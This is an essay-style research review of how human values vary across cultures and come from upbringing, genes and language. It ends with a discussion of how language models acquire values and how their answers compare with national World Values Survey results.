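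### Accidents and intentions

Games reveal little about what people consider wrong. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues told stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa. In the stories, a man took someone else's bag, poisoned a well, hit somebody or ate a forbidden food. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or he had reason to avoid it. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much he deserved punishment and what people would think of him.

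Overall, the odds of a rating one step harsher on a five-point scale were five times as high when the act was deliberate. This effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among the Himba of Namibia. It also varied by act. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning, but only by 1.5 for the food taboo. Each society had about 32 participants, and only about 16 of them heard the deliberate version of any one story, so results for a single story in a single society are uncertain.

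Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, later argued against concluding that some societies ignore intentions. All ten societies, including Yasawa, were lenient towards a man who hit someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe people in Madagascar who think that incest brings disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related. The same people distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and killing it on purpose. Americans tend to ignore intent when they judge speeding. People who rely on scarce water may feel that anyone who puts anything in a well is careless, even if he meant no harm.

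Barrett and Saxe also make a weaker statistical argument. They note that in the 2016 data, societies differed about twice as much in how they judged each kind of act as in the general weight they gave to intent. But the larger figure measures how bad the acts seemed regardless of intent. The variation in the effect of intent across combinations of society and act is more relevant. In the original paper's models, that variance was 0.23, compared with 0.26 for the general weight given to intent. Societies therefore seem to differ about equally in how much intentions matter in general and in which acts they matter for.

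### The WEIRD problem

The idea that everyone judges by intentions came mostly from research on Westerners. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychology in general relies too heavily on such participants, whom they called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). In one count they cited, 96% of participants in studies from leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. They argued that these participants are often unusual, which makes them a poor basis for claims about human nature.

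In the punishment experiments, for example, letting people punish each other made no significant difference to cooperation in five of the 16 cities. In earlier studies with similar designs in the United States and Western Europe, it had always increased cooperation.

Later studies, such as those described earlier of infants in 37 laboratories and children in eight societies, have recruited much more widely. *Small-scale utilitarianism* tested Nicaraguan farmers on runaway-trolley dilemmas and found them quite willing to sacrifice one person to save several. This wider research also gives little reason to treat people outside the West as one type. Average ultimatum offers were above the students' average in some small-scale societies and below it in others. When punishment was possible, students in Seoul and Chengdu contributed 14.7 and 13.9 tokens, about the same as students in Bonn (14.5)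 and Melbourne (14.1).

### What people everywhere seem to agree on

Several studies have looked for values that all societies share, though they mean different things by "universal". Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, start from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

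- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

They then searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for moral judgements about these behaviours. The judgements they found were favourable. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and they appeared equally often in every region of the world.

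"Universal" here means that where the records include a moral judgement of the behaviour, it is positive. Societies can still differ in how much they value the behaviour. Curry and colleagues, who count revenge as a form of reciprocity, cite earlier findings that 77 of 83 societies had at least moderate loyalty to the local community, but only 48 of 80 prescribed revenge.

The one apparent exception was a society that approved of a kind of theft because it was a courageous show of dominance. Whitehouse describes it in a passage from his book *Inheritance*, quoted in Vridar's *Universals of Morality (without God)* (2024), and treats it as bravery taking priority over property. That may be right, but the theory allows any of the seven to be bad when it gets in the way of some greater cooperation, and its list includes both dominance and deference, so a defender could explain away many exceptions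 like this.

The evidence supports a shared list of virtues, which is less than Curry claimed when he told Quartz that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code" (*The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*). A code would also have to settle conflicts between virtues, such as whether an official should give a job to his cousin, and specify what each virtue requires. People in Chicago and Bhubaneswar probably agree that a son has duties to his dead father, but probably disagree about whether those duties include avoiding chicken.

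The psychologist Shalom Schwartz found a different kind of universal, in how values relate to one another. In research published in 1992, he asked people in 20 countries, many of them students, to rate dozens of values as guiding principles in their lives. The values fell into ten groups that could be arranged in a circle. People who rated one group highly tended to rate its neighbours highly too, and the groups opposite lower. For example, people who prized power and achievement tended to put less weight on equality and the welfare of others, while those who prized tradition and conformity tended to put less weight on novelty and independence.

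Schwartz and others have since found roughly this circle in dozens of countries, although his first questionnaire worked poorly in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, so he designed a simpler one. The circle shows which values conflict, not which ones people rank highest, so two people could rank all ten in opposite orders and both fit it. But average rankings are fairly similar across countries, with benevolence near the top almost everywhere and power near the bottom.

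The same way of judging can also lead people to different judgements. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that adults in these societies tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. A machine could learn this pattern correctly and still need to know who the local authorities were and what they approved of.

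### Countries and the people in them

The Global Preferences Survey, reported in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), covered 80,000 people, far more than any of the experiments. It used representative samples from 76 countries that together have about 90% of the world's population. The survey measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and willingness to return favours (positive reciprocity) and to punish unfairness (negative reciprocity). To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose between a payment today and a larger one in a year, then raised or lowered the later payment over five questions to find the point where the person was indifferent between the two. They also asked people to rate their own willingness to wait. These traits are narrower than values, and trust is partly a belief about other people.

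The table shows how much of the variance in each trait lies between countries, and how many of the 2,850 pairs of countries have averages that differ significantly at the 1% level.

| Trait | Variance between countries | Pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 83% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 80% |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 81% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 78% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 78% |
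| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 79% |

The remaining 86.5% to 93% of the variation is among people in the same country. The two columns are consistent because the samples are large. With 1,000 people in each country, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation is enough to be statistically significant, even though it is almost no help in predicting any one person's values.

The overlap between two populations is easy to calculate if the scores in each follow a bell curve. The chance that a random person from country A scores higher than a random person from country B is

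P(A > B) = Φ(d / (σ√2))

Here d is the gap between the two averages, σ is the standard deviation within each country, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For patience, σ is √0.865, or 0.93. A gap of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a probability of only 53%. The average for the United States, Canada and Australia is 0.94 standard deviations above the South American average, one of the largest regional gaps in the survey. Even with that gap, a random South American would be more patient than a random person from those three countries about one time in four.

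The reliability of these shares depends on the questions. Falk and colleagues had each question translated into the local language and back again, and adjusted the sums of money to local incomes. Trials in 22 countries showed that a question about punishing unfairness confused some people, so the researchers split it in two. But they had chosen and weighted the questions by how well these predicted behaviour in experiments in Germany, and the best questions for Germans may not be the best elsewhere. Their results also don't always match those of other surveys. Countries' altruism scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with answers to a World Values Survey question about doing good for society. For trust, the correlation was 0.49.

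Some people also avoid the ends of a rating scale, and others agree with almost anything. If these habits are more common in some countries, they will look like differences in values. The scores for trust and negative reciprocity are especially vulnerable to this because they come entirely from self-ratings. Schwartz corrects for it by subtracting each person's average rating from all of their answers, but the corrected scores show only how important each value is relative to that person's other values. Random error, by contrast, makes countries look more alike than they are, because it counts as variation within countries. If half of all the variation in patience were random error, differences between countries would account for 27% of the real variation instead of 13.5%.

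Even 27% would leave most of the variation within countries, which is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to learn a national average. On the published figures, assuming that everyone has their country's average level of patience, rather than the world average, would reduce the machine's average squared error by only 13.5%. National averages may work better for specific norms, such as the mourning rules on which people in Chicago and Bhubaneswar disagreed.

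An average can also describe a position that few people hold. When Henrich and colleagues ran a public goods game with students at the University of Michigan, the average contribution was 43%, but a third of the students gave nothing and about a quarter gave everything.

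## Are the differences caused by upbringing or by genes?

Religious parents tend to have religious children, and generous parents tend to have generous children. The resemblance could come from upbringing or from the genes parents pass on, so it proves little on its own. The cleanest test would be to change the surroundings of some children, chosen at random, and leave other children's alone. Researchers can rarely do this, but a group of economists in Germany did.

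### A year with a mentor

Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, tested whether a mentor from outside the family could make children more prosocial, meaning more willing to help, share with and trust others. They wrote to families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged seven to nine, and 590 disadvantaged families signed up. A family counted as disadvantaged if it had a low income or a single parent, or if neither parent had the school certificate that German universities require. The researchers picked 212 of these at random and passed their addresses to Balu und Du ("Baloo and You"), a non-profit programme that matches primary school children with volunteer mentors, mostly university students. The other 378 families were the control group.

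A mentor and child typically spent one afternoon a week together, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. They met 23 times on average, for about 92 hours in all. The mentors did not know what the researchers would measure, so they could not coach the children for it.

After the year ended, interviewers who did not know which children had mentors tested all of them in three ways. In three games, each child chose how many "stars", which bought toys, to keep and how many to give to another child. The recipient in one game was a child in Togo, and the recipients were actually given toys. The children also rated three statements such as "One can trust other people", and their mothers rated how considerate and helpful they were. The overall score was the average of the three measures.

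Children whose families were offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on prosociality than the control group. If we picked one child from each group at random, the child whose family was offered a mentor would be the more prosocial one about 58% of the time. Two years later the difference was still 0.22 standard deviations. The control group scored 0.23 below a group of better-off children from the same cities, while the children offered a mentor scored about the same as the better-off group. These results include the 26% of selected families who never got a mentor, often because there weren't enough mentors. Among children who did get one, the estimated effect was about 0.4.

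Because a random draw decided who got the offer, genes cannot explain the difference. It is less clear that the children's values changed. A child who spends a year with a kind stranger has good reason to believe that people can be trusted, whatever he values. But the children also gave away more stars, which is harder to explain as a change of belief. The mothers' ratings rose too little to rule out chance, so the mothers' gratitude did not produce the result.

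The children seem to have become more like their mentors. On average, the mentors scored more than a standard deviation above the disadvantaged mothers on prosociality, and the programme helped children most when their mothers scored low. It had no detectable effect on patience or risk taking, on which mentors and mothers hardly differed. Kosse and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of the effect to the mentor's own prosociality and another 20% to extra time in conversation, games and similar activities. This breakdown is less certain than the main result because they randomised the offer of a mentor but not the kind of mentor.

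### A border, a textbook and a birthplace

The division of Germany came close to randomly assigning children to a political system. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans' answers to surveys from 1997 and 2002. East Germans were more likely to say that the state should provide for people who were old, sick or out of work, even after the researchers allowed for their lower incomes. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It was also shrinking fast enough to disappear in one or two generations.

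The two populations differed from the start more than this comparison allows. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the regions already differed in many ways before the Second World War, and that a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. People who disliked state control presumably had more reason to leave. The earlier differences and the migration could explain part of the gap, but they explain less well why it began to close after reunification.

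Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced new high school textbooks, which the government openly intended to shape pupils' political views. Since the provinces switched in different years, students who started high school a year apart could have studied different books. Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Those who had used the new books viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed. Some may simply have remembered the approved answers, which students at a top university are probably good at doing. But genes are unlikely to explain the difference in their answers, because students who started high school just before and just after the change should be genetically similar.

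Children of migrants grow up in one society with parents from another. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used the 1970 US census to study women aged 30 to 40 born in America to foreign parents. In *Culture* (2009), they report that these women tended to work more if women in their parents' country had worked more around 1950, and to have more children if birth rates there had been high. These women faced American laws and wages, so the link to their parents' country must have come through their families or the migrant communities around them. Genes could in principle explain the link, but birth rates change far too fast for genes to be the main explanation, as when Italy's fell by more than half between 1964 and 1995.

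### What heritability measures

All of these studies show that surroundings can change what people want. They do not show how much of the ordinary variation between people comes from surroundings, which is the usual subject of behaviour genetics. The field's central measure is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within one population that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = V(G) / (V(G) + V(E))

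V(G) is the variance associated with genetic differences, and V(E) is the variance associated with everything else, including measurement error. The formula assumes that people's genes are unrelated to their surroundings, which is often untrue.

Suppose we measure how strongly people in some country believe that they have duties to their ancestors. Some schools teach this and others don't, and V(E) and V(G) are both 1. Heritability is then 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. Now the government makes every school teach the same lesson, and V(E) falls to 0.25. Heritability rises to 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, even though nobody's genes have changed and pupils still learn the belief in class. It rises because the schools no longer add to the differences between pupils.

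A neighbouring country has the same mix of genes, but all its schools teach that the dead are owed nothing. Everyone there scores two points lower than they would have with the first country's lessons. Heritability is also 0.8 there, yet schooling explains the entire two-point gap between the countries. If the countries are the same size and we analyse them as one population, the gap adds 1 to the total variance and heritability drops to 1 / 2.25, or 0.44. In a real example, *Worldwide Well-Being* estimates that the heritability of well-being is somewhat lower for the world as a whole than within nations, because differences between countries add to the total variance.

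Height is about 80% heritable in rich countries, but South Korean women born in 1996 were some 20 centimetres taller than those born in 1896. Better food and health made almost everyone taller. In the same way, giving every child a mentor could make the next generation more generous without changing the heritability of generosity.

A trait can also depend on genes yet have low heritability. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* gives the example of the number of fingers on a hand. Genes are the reason people grow five, but much of the variation in number comes from accidents with machinery. Values that nearly everyone shares, such as caring for one's children, could have a thoroughly genetic basis that twin studies would not detect.

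Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture changes heritability in partly predictable ways, using skin cancer as their main example. In a sunny country without sunscreen, pale people have a much higher risk than dark-skinned people, so the genes for skin colour matter a lot. As sunscreen spreads, those genes matter less and heritability should fall. Tanning salons would raise it again. The heritability of skin cancer therefore depends on the place and time in which it is measured. Uchiyama and colleagues say they know of no test of these predictions for skin cancer.

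Religion may work in a similar way. An inborn liking for ritual makes little difference to who goes to church where the neighbours expect everyone to attend, but it could make a large difference where people are free to stay away. If so, a twin study would find that genes explained more of the variation in churchgoing as the social norm weakened.

### Twins, adoptees and politics

Most estimates of heritability come from comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins also have equally similar surroundings, the correlations between them should be

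r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = ½h² + c²

Here h² is heritability and c² is the share of the variance due to surroundings the twins have in common. Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives h².

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites earlier correlations between German twins. For authoritarianism, which is roughly a preference for obedience and convention, the correlation was 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. This gives a heritability (h²) of 0.56 and a shared-environment effect (c²) of 0.32. For social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups, with one's own on top, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, so h² is only 0.08 and c² is 0.58.

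The second result probably exaggerates the role of the home. Husbands and wives tend to have similar political attitudes, so fraternal twins with like-minded parents share more than half of the relevant genes. The simple formulas count this extra genetic resemblance as an effect of shared surroundings. When the earlier study used data from the parents to correct for this, its estimates for shared surroundings fell.

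The table's estimates for conservatism come from *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, which reviews earlier research, and those for authoritarianism and social dominance come from the review by Kandler and colleagues. The estimates for religion come from a 2005 study by Laura Koenig and colleagues, who asked 273 pairs of male twins, aged about 33 on average, how religious they were at the time and how religious they had been when growing up.

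| Attitude | Age or group | Genes | Shared surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiousness | Adolescence, as remembered | 12% | 56% |
| Religiousness | About 33 | 44% | 18% |
| Conservatism | Men, Virginia | 65% | not given |
| Conservatism | Women, Virginia | 45% | not given |
| Conservatism | Twins who grew up apart | 56% | not given |
| Authoritarianism | Several studies | 30–50% | 10–30% |
| Social dominance | Several studies | about 30% | about 10% |

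The figures on religion suggest that the family home matters a lot while people live in it and much less afterwards. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) found a sharper version of the same pattern in politics. Between the ages of 9 and 17, the study detected no genetic influence on political attitudes, while the influence of the family grew. Among people in their early twenties who had left home, genes had a sizeable influence. People who move out can choose their friends and what they read, and their choices may reflect inborn differences that living with their parents had kept from showing.

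Kandler and colleagues expected to find this pattern too. They studied 1,440 families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27, including many of the twins' parents and siblings. But the genetic share of authoritarianism and social dominance did not differ significantly between the three ages. The only clear change was that the surroundings twins share with each other, but not with their other siblings, mattered more for authoritarianism in the older groups. This may be because adult twins keep influencing each other's opinions.

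This test is weaker than it looks. Each attitude was measured with four questions, and the answers were only weakly correlated. The youngest twins were 15, so the test could not detect any increase in genetic influence before that age. Neither study followed the same people from childhood into adulthood. Hatemi and colleagues followed children through adolescence but took their adults from a different group. In my reading of the table, the increase with age has more support than the null result, but its exact size is unreliable.

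Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested whether identical twins are more alike politically because people treat them alike and so give them more similar lives, which is a standard objection to twin studies. They found little support for this kind of explanation. The twins who grew up apart are also evidence against the objection, since they had no shared home to make them alike.

Parents also influence their children by teaching them, and studies can mistake this influence for a genetic one. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* reports that standard estimates of the heritability of IQ, 0.5 to 0.8, fall to between 0.29 and 0.42 in models that let parents pass the trait on culturally. Estimates for attitudes may be too high for the same reason. Kandler and colleagues allowed for such teaching and still found genetic influence on both attitudes. For authoritarianism, they also found that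 parents influenced their children in ways that did not depend on genes, and that authoritarian parents tend to pass on genes associated with the attitude and also raise their children in ways that encourage it.

Adoption separates the effects of upbringing from those of genes, because adoptive parents raise children who did not inherit their genes. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes it measured, both parents had influenced their children through genes and through upbringing. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the effects of upbringing were largest for egalitarianism and general political orientation. Swedish adoptees are more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents do.

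*It Runs in the Family*, a study of Swedish adoptees who stood for political office, found strong effects of the adoptive home and describes them as hard to reconcile with twin studies, which usually find that shared surroundings have little effect. Part of the disagreement may come from the units in which effects are reported. A correlation of 0.2 between adoptive parents' attitudes and their children's would persuade most people that upbringing mattered, but it would account for only 4% of the variance in the children's attitudes.

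Genes may also influence people's initial views more than how those views later change. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study that surveyed 2,471 pairs of twins in 2009, 2012 and 2019. Genetic differences helped explain the twins' political views at the start, but not how those views changed over the next ten years.

### The argument over shard theory

In 2022, people who work on AI alignment argued about this evidence. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner had proposed shard theory, the idea that people learn their values during life, starting from fairly simple inborn reward circuits. When a toddler tastes juice, for example, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led her to it. After enough repetitions she has a "shard", a set of learned tendencies that becomes active when juice is around and steers her towards it. Adult values would be more elaborate results of the same process.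 If so, AI designers might learn from how simple rewards produce complicated values in people.

Pope and Turner's main argument is that genes are limited in what they can specify. For example, a child can't fear death in the abstract until she has a concept of death, which she forms from experience. The exact position of the neurons that hold this concept differs from one brain to the next, so the genome can't contain an instruction to connect them to fear.

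Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that this came close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He cited a 2015 review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, which found an average heritability of 49%, and research that put the heritability of political values at about 40%. He argued that if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth and people learned everything else from experience, heritability should fall as people grow up, but it often rises. He also pointed out that genes can build hearts and spines without access to a finished heart or spine.

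Pope was surprised by the charge. He roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variance in any given trait, including values, and said the theory was about how genes exert that influence. Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain had inspired much of shard theory, replied that heritability should rise with age if people differ in their inborn rewards. A sheltered child with an inborn sympathy for authoritarian ideas won't become an authoritarian if she never meets those ideas, but they will appeal to her when she comes across them as an adult. Byrnes also said that there can't be a separate gene for each of the thousands of things he likes, such as a certain brand of chocolate or a certain river.

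Pope and Byrnes are right that heritability doesn't refute their view. For example, people who taste bitterness strongly are more likely to grow up disliking Brussels sprouts. They learn the dislike by eating sprouts, but the difference between them and other people is partly genetic. Miller's point about hearts shows that natural selection can favour a fear of death, which Pope and Turner accept, but it doesn't show how a growing brain develops that fear.

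Pope says the theory doesn't strongly predict any specific level of heritability, but that also means twin studies can't support it. Miller is right that the twin and adoption studies are strong evidence against a cruder version, in which everyone has the same reward circuits and all differences in values come from experience.

Experiments that control what an animal experiences reveal more about how genes and experience shape behavior. In the 1980s, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka found that laboratory rhesus monkeys that had never seen a snake were not afraid of snakes, but became afraid after watching videos of other monkeys reacting to them with terror. Monkeys that watched videos edited to make the terror seem to be about flowers did not learn to fear flowers. The monkeys had to learn the fear from others, as shard theory would suggest, but they learned some fears much more readily than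 others. A theory of human values probably needs to account for both findings.

Miller thought that machines could use heritability, for instance by guessing a person's values from those of relatives. The gain would be modest. With a heritability of 0.4, genes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.2 between parent and child, so knowing the parent's position would reduce a machine's average squared error by 4%. For patience, knowing someone's country reduced the error by more than that. Miller also suggested using people's DNA directly, but at that heritability even a perfect genetic score could account for no more than 40% of the variation.

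### Drives, minds and history

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested a way to account for both genes and upbringing. They describe human values as a combination of drives we share with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural history. Their account of the drives relies on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in mammalian brains, including fear, care for the young, play and distress at separation. They hope knowledge of these systems could give a value learner a better starting point than behaviour alone.

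This list of influences is sensible, but it would be a mistake to ask what percentage of a value comes from each, because heritability only divides up differences between people. The twin studies also come mostly from rich Western countries, so they are little help in explaining the gap between, say, Chicago and Bhubaneswar. Culture could explain all of that gap even if every attitude in both cities were highly heritable. The studies do make it unlikely that a machine could infer a person's values from her upbringing alone. Two sisters from the same home, school and church can end up with different politics, partly because their genes differ.

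The mourning son in Bhubaneswar shows how these influences combine. He probably shares his distress at losing a parent with many mammals, while it takes a human mind to think of a soul that has not yet found rest. A machine would not infer from either of these that he must not eat chicken the day after his father's death. It would have to learn that rule from the people who keep it.

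## Does language shape the values of people and of language models?

A son in Bhubaneswar learns how to mourn largely from what his relatives tell him, and a language model can read about the same rules in books and on websites. People who say that language shapes values may mean any of three things. The testimony claim is that people pick up values from what others tell them, including in stories. The vocabulary claim is that the words and grammar of a language make some values easier to notice, or even possible to think about. The switching claim is that the same person judges differently depending on which language she is using.

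The testimony claim is hardly in doubt. China's new textbooks seem to have changed students' political opinions, and the textbooks were in a language the students already spoke. The vocabulary and switching claims are more controversial.

### The footbridge in a second language

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, tested the switching claim with a well-known dilemma. A small train will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge onto the track, which would stop the train but kill him. In the first experiment, 317 people in four countries read the story in a randomly assigned language, either their native one or one they had learned later. In their native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% in the foreign one. The gap was larger in a second experiment with 725 students, at 18% against 44%.

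People who struggle with a language might answer at random, which would raise a figure of 18% towards 50%. To check this, the researchers also used a version in which pulling a switch diverts the train towards one man. About 81% of people would pull the switch when asked in their native language. Random answers should have lowered that figure in the foreign language, but it was 80%.

The second experiment also tested whether using a language shifts people toward the morality of its culture. Some of the students were native English speakers who had learned Spanish, and the others were native Spanish speakers who had learned English. Both groups chose to push the man more often in their foreign language. Among the English speakers, 40% chose to push him in Spanish and 18% in English, while among the Spanish speakers, 47% did so in English and 19% in Spanish. The difference therefore came from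 the language being foreign, because if Spanish itself made people think more about the common good, both groups should have pushed him more often in Spanish.

The true effect is probably much smaller than these figures. In the second experiment, whole classes answered in the same language, but the statistical test treated every student as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a later meta-analysis that found an effect only for dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and even that effect was below the usual threshold for "small". If 20% would push the man in their native language, using a foreign language would raise that share by less than about nine percentage points.

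Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls the emotions. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that it dulled emotions in both dilemmas but changed judgements only in the footbridge dilemma, and that the emotions did not account for the change. They suggest that people have less access to their knowledge of norms in a foreign language. This makes sense if people store a rule together with the words their parents used to teach it. *Thinking in a Non-native Language* reports that people also feel less bad about omens such as a broken mirror when considering them in a foreign language, which fits either explanation.

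### Tenses and other minds

The best-known statistical evidence for the vocabulary claim is about saving money. English speakers have to say "it will rain tomorrow", while German speakers can say the equivalent of "it rains tomorrow". In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (2013), the economist Keith Chen argued that having to mark the future makes it feel more distant. He compared households in the same country with similar incomes, education and family structures but different languages. Those whose language did not require a future tense were 31% more likely to have saved in a given year.

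Chen had treated languages as independent, but many descend from a common ancestor. A group of related peoples could have inherited both a grammar and a habit of thrift without either causing the other. Seán Roberts, James Winters and Chen allowed for this in *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (2015). The correlation weakened and was not significant under their strictest tests, though it held in several others. They recommended running experiments rather than looking for more correlations. Even if the effect is real, it concerns patience, which is more a preference than a value.

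Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas had better evidence, because they observed the same people as their language changed. Deaf Nicaraguans had no common sign language until the late 1970s, when new schools brought together deaf children, who began to create one. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas report that adults who had learned an early form of this language used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and tended to fail a test of whether they understood that people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are mistaken. Over the next two years, those whose language developed also got better at the test.

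This matters for values because excusing an accidental poisoning requires understanding that the poisoner thought the powder was sugar. The study therefore gives the vocabulary claim some indirect support. But it involved few people, and those who learned signs for thinking presumably also had more conversations about what others thought, which could have helped them as much as the signs did.

None of this shows that speakers of an established language cannot think of a value they have no word for. English has no exact equivalent of *harambee*, but "a village collection for something like a school or road" conveys most of it. Having a word may still help people notice when a value applies. Orma players saw at once that a game with a common pot was a harambee, although their experience of real collections could explain that just as well.

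### How values get into a language model

A language model gets its values, or whatever it has in place of them, in two main stages. Developers first train it to predict text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Many kinds of people could have written a given passage, so good prediction involves guessing who is writing. In an idealised form,

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(writer | text so far) × P(next word | writer, text so far)

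where the sum is over kinds of writer. Suppose a passage begins "The day after his father died, the son ate". Say that 95% of such passages come from writers with no rule against eating meat in mourning, who continue with "chicken" 20% of the time, and 5% come from writers who keep such a rule, who do so 1% of the time. The model should give "chicken" a probability of 19%. If the passage mentions Bhubaneswar, the shares might change to 10% and 90%, and the probability falls to about 3%. The model has learned both customs, and clues in the text determine which one it reproduces.

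Developers then train the model on ratings of its answers, often with written instructions or principles for the raters. This makes the model much more likely to use some of the voices in the mixture than others. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions models expressed with those of groups of Americans, and found that models trained on human feedback were closest to people who were educated, well off and liberal. The raters may not have shared these traits. When OpenAI surveyed the people who rated answers for its early instruction-following models, more were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American, though all of them were following OpenAI's instructions. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of a model's outlook comes from the raters, the instructions or the original text, because companies seldom publish their training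 data.

### Asking about a country and asking in its language

Two projects from 2023, both described in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), set the pattern for comparing models with national surveys. Researchers at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA from 353 World Values Survey questions and 2,203 Pew questions. *Which Humans?*, by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, compared 1,000 GPT-3.5 answers to each question with the answers of people in 65 nations. GPT-3.5's answers resembled people's answers less in nations that were culturally further from the United States. The Anthropic team likewise found that its model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country changed its answers, but translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring its answers closer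 to those of that language's speakers.

Current models match a country's survey results much more closely when the question names the country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on ten World Values Survey indicators for 40 countries. They placed the answers on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. When the question named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49–0.62 units away from a country's latest survey result. Naming the country cut this to 0.15–0.24 units. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

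Daryani and colleagues also conclude that the models' answers about a country are 4.5 to 7 years out of date, but their method exaggerates the lag. They matched each answer to the nearest of the country's three or four past surveys, so an error could make a model look out of date but never ahead of its time. Claude's answers were 0.97 surveys behind on average, whereas picking one of three surveys at random would average 1 behind. The evidence that models underestimate change is better. When the questions gave the year, the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of the change in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction.

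Naming a country makes a model answer like its people more reliably than asking in their language. Still, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) reported in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*) that language alone makes models answer more like its speakers. They gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same questions in English and Chinese. In Chinese, both models put more weight on the group and were more inclined to explain behaviour by the situation. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives an example: when choosing a slogan for an insurance company, GPT leaned towards one about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English.

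Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, ran similar tests on eight models with more questions and found no overall effect of language, though a few models changed on particular tasks. Their methods limit how strongly this counts against Lu and colleagues' finding. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang had to write new ones. They also made the models justify every answer, which can change the answer. For one task they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages, which probably removed much of the difference they were looking for. Other comparisons suggest that the effect depends on the model. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), GPT-4.1's answers were close to China's when it was asked in Chinese, while GPT-4o's remained closer to those of the United States.

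Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared several ways of asking four models 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how far the answers moved from the model's plain English answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much closer this brought them to the answers of the matching group of people. A minus sign means they moved further from that group's answers.

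| Model | Movement from language alone | Closer: language alone | Closer: user's country named | Closer: model plays a local | Closer: model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
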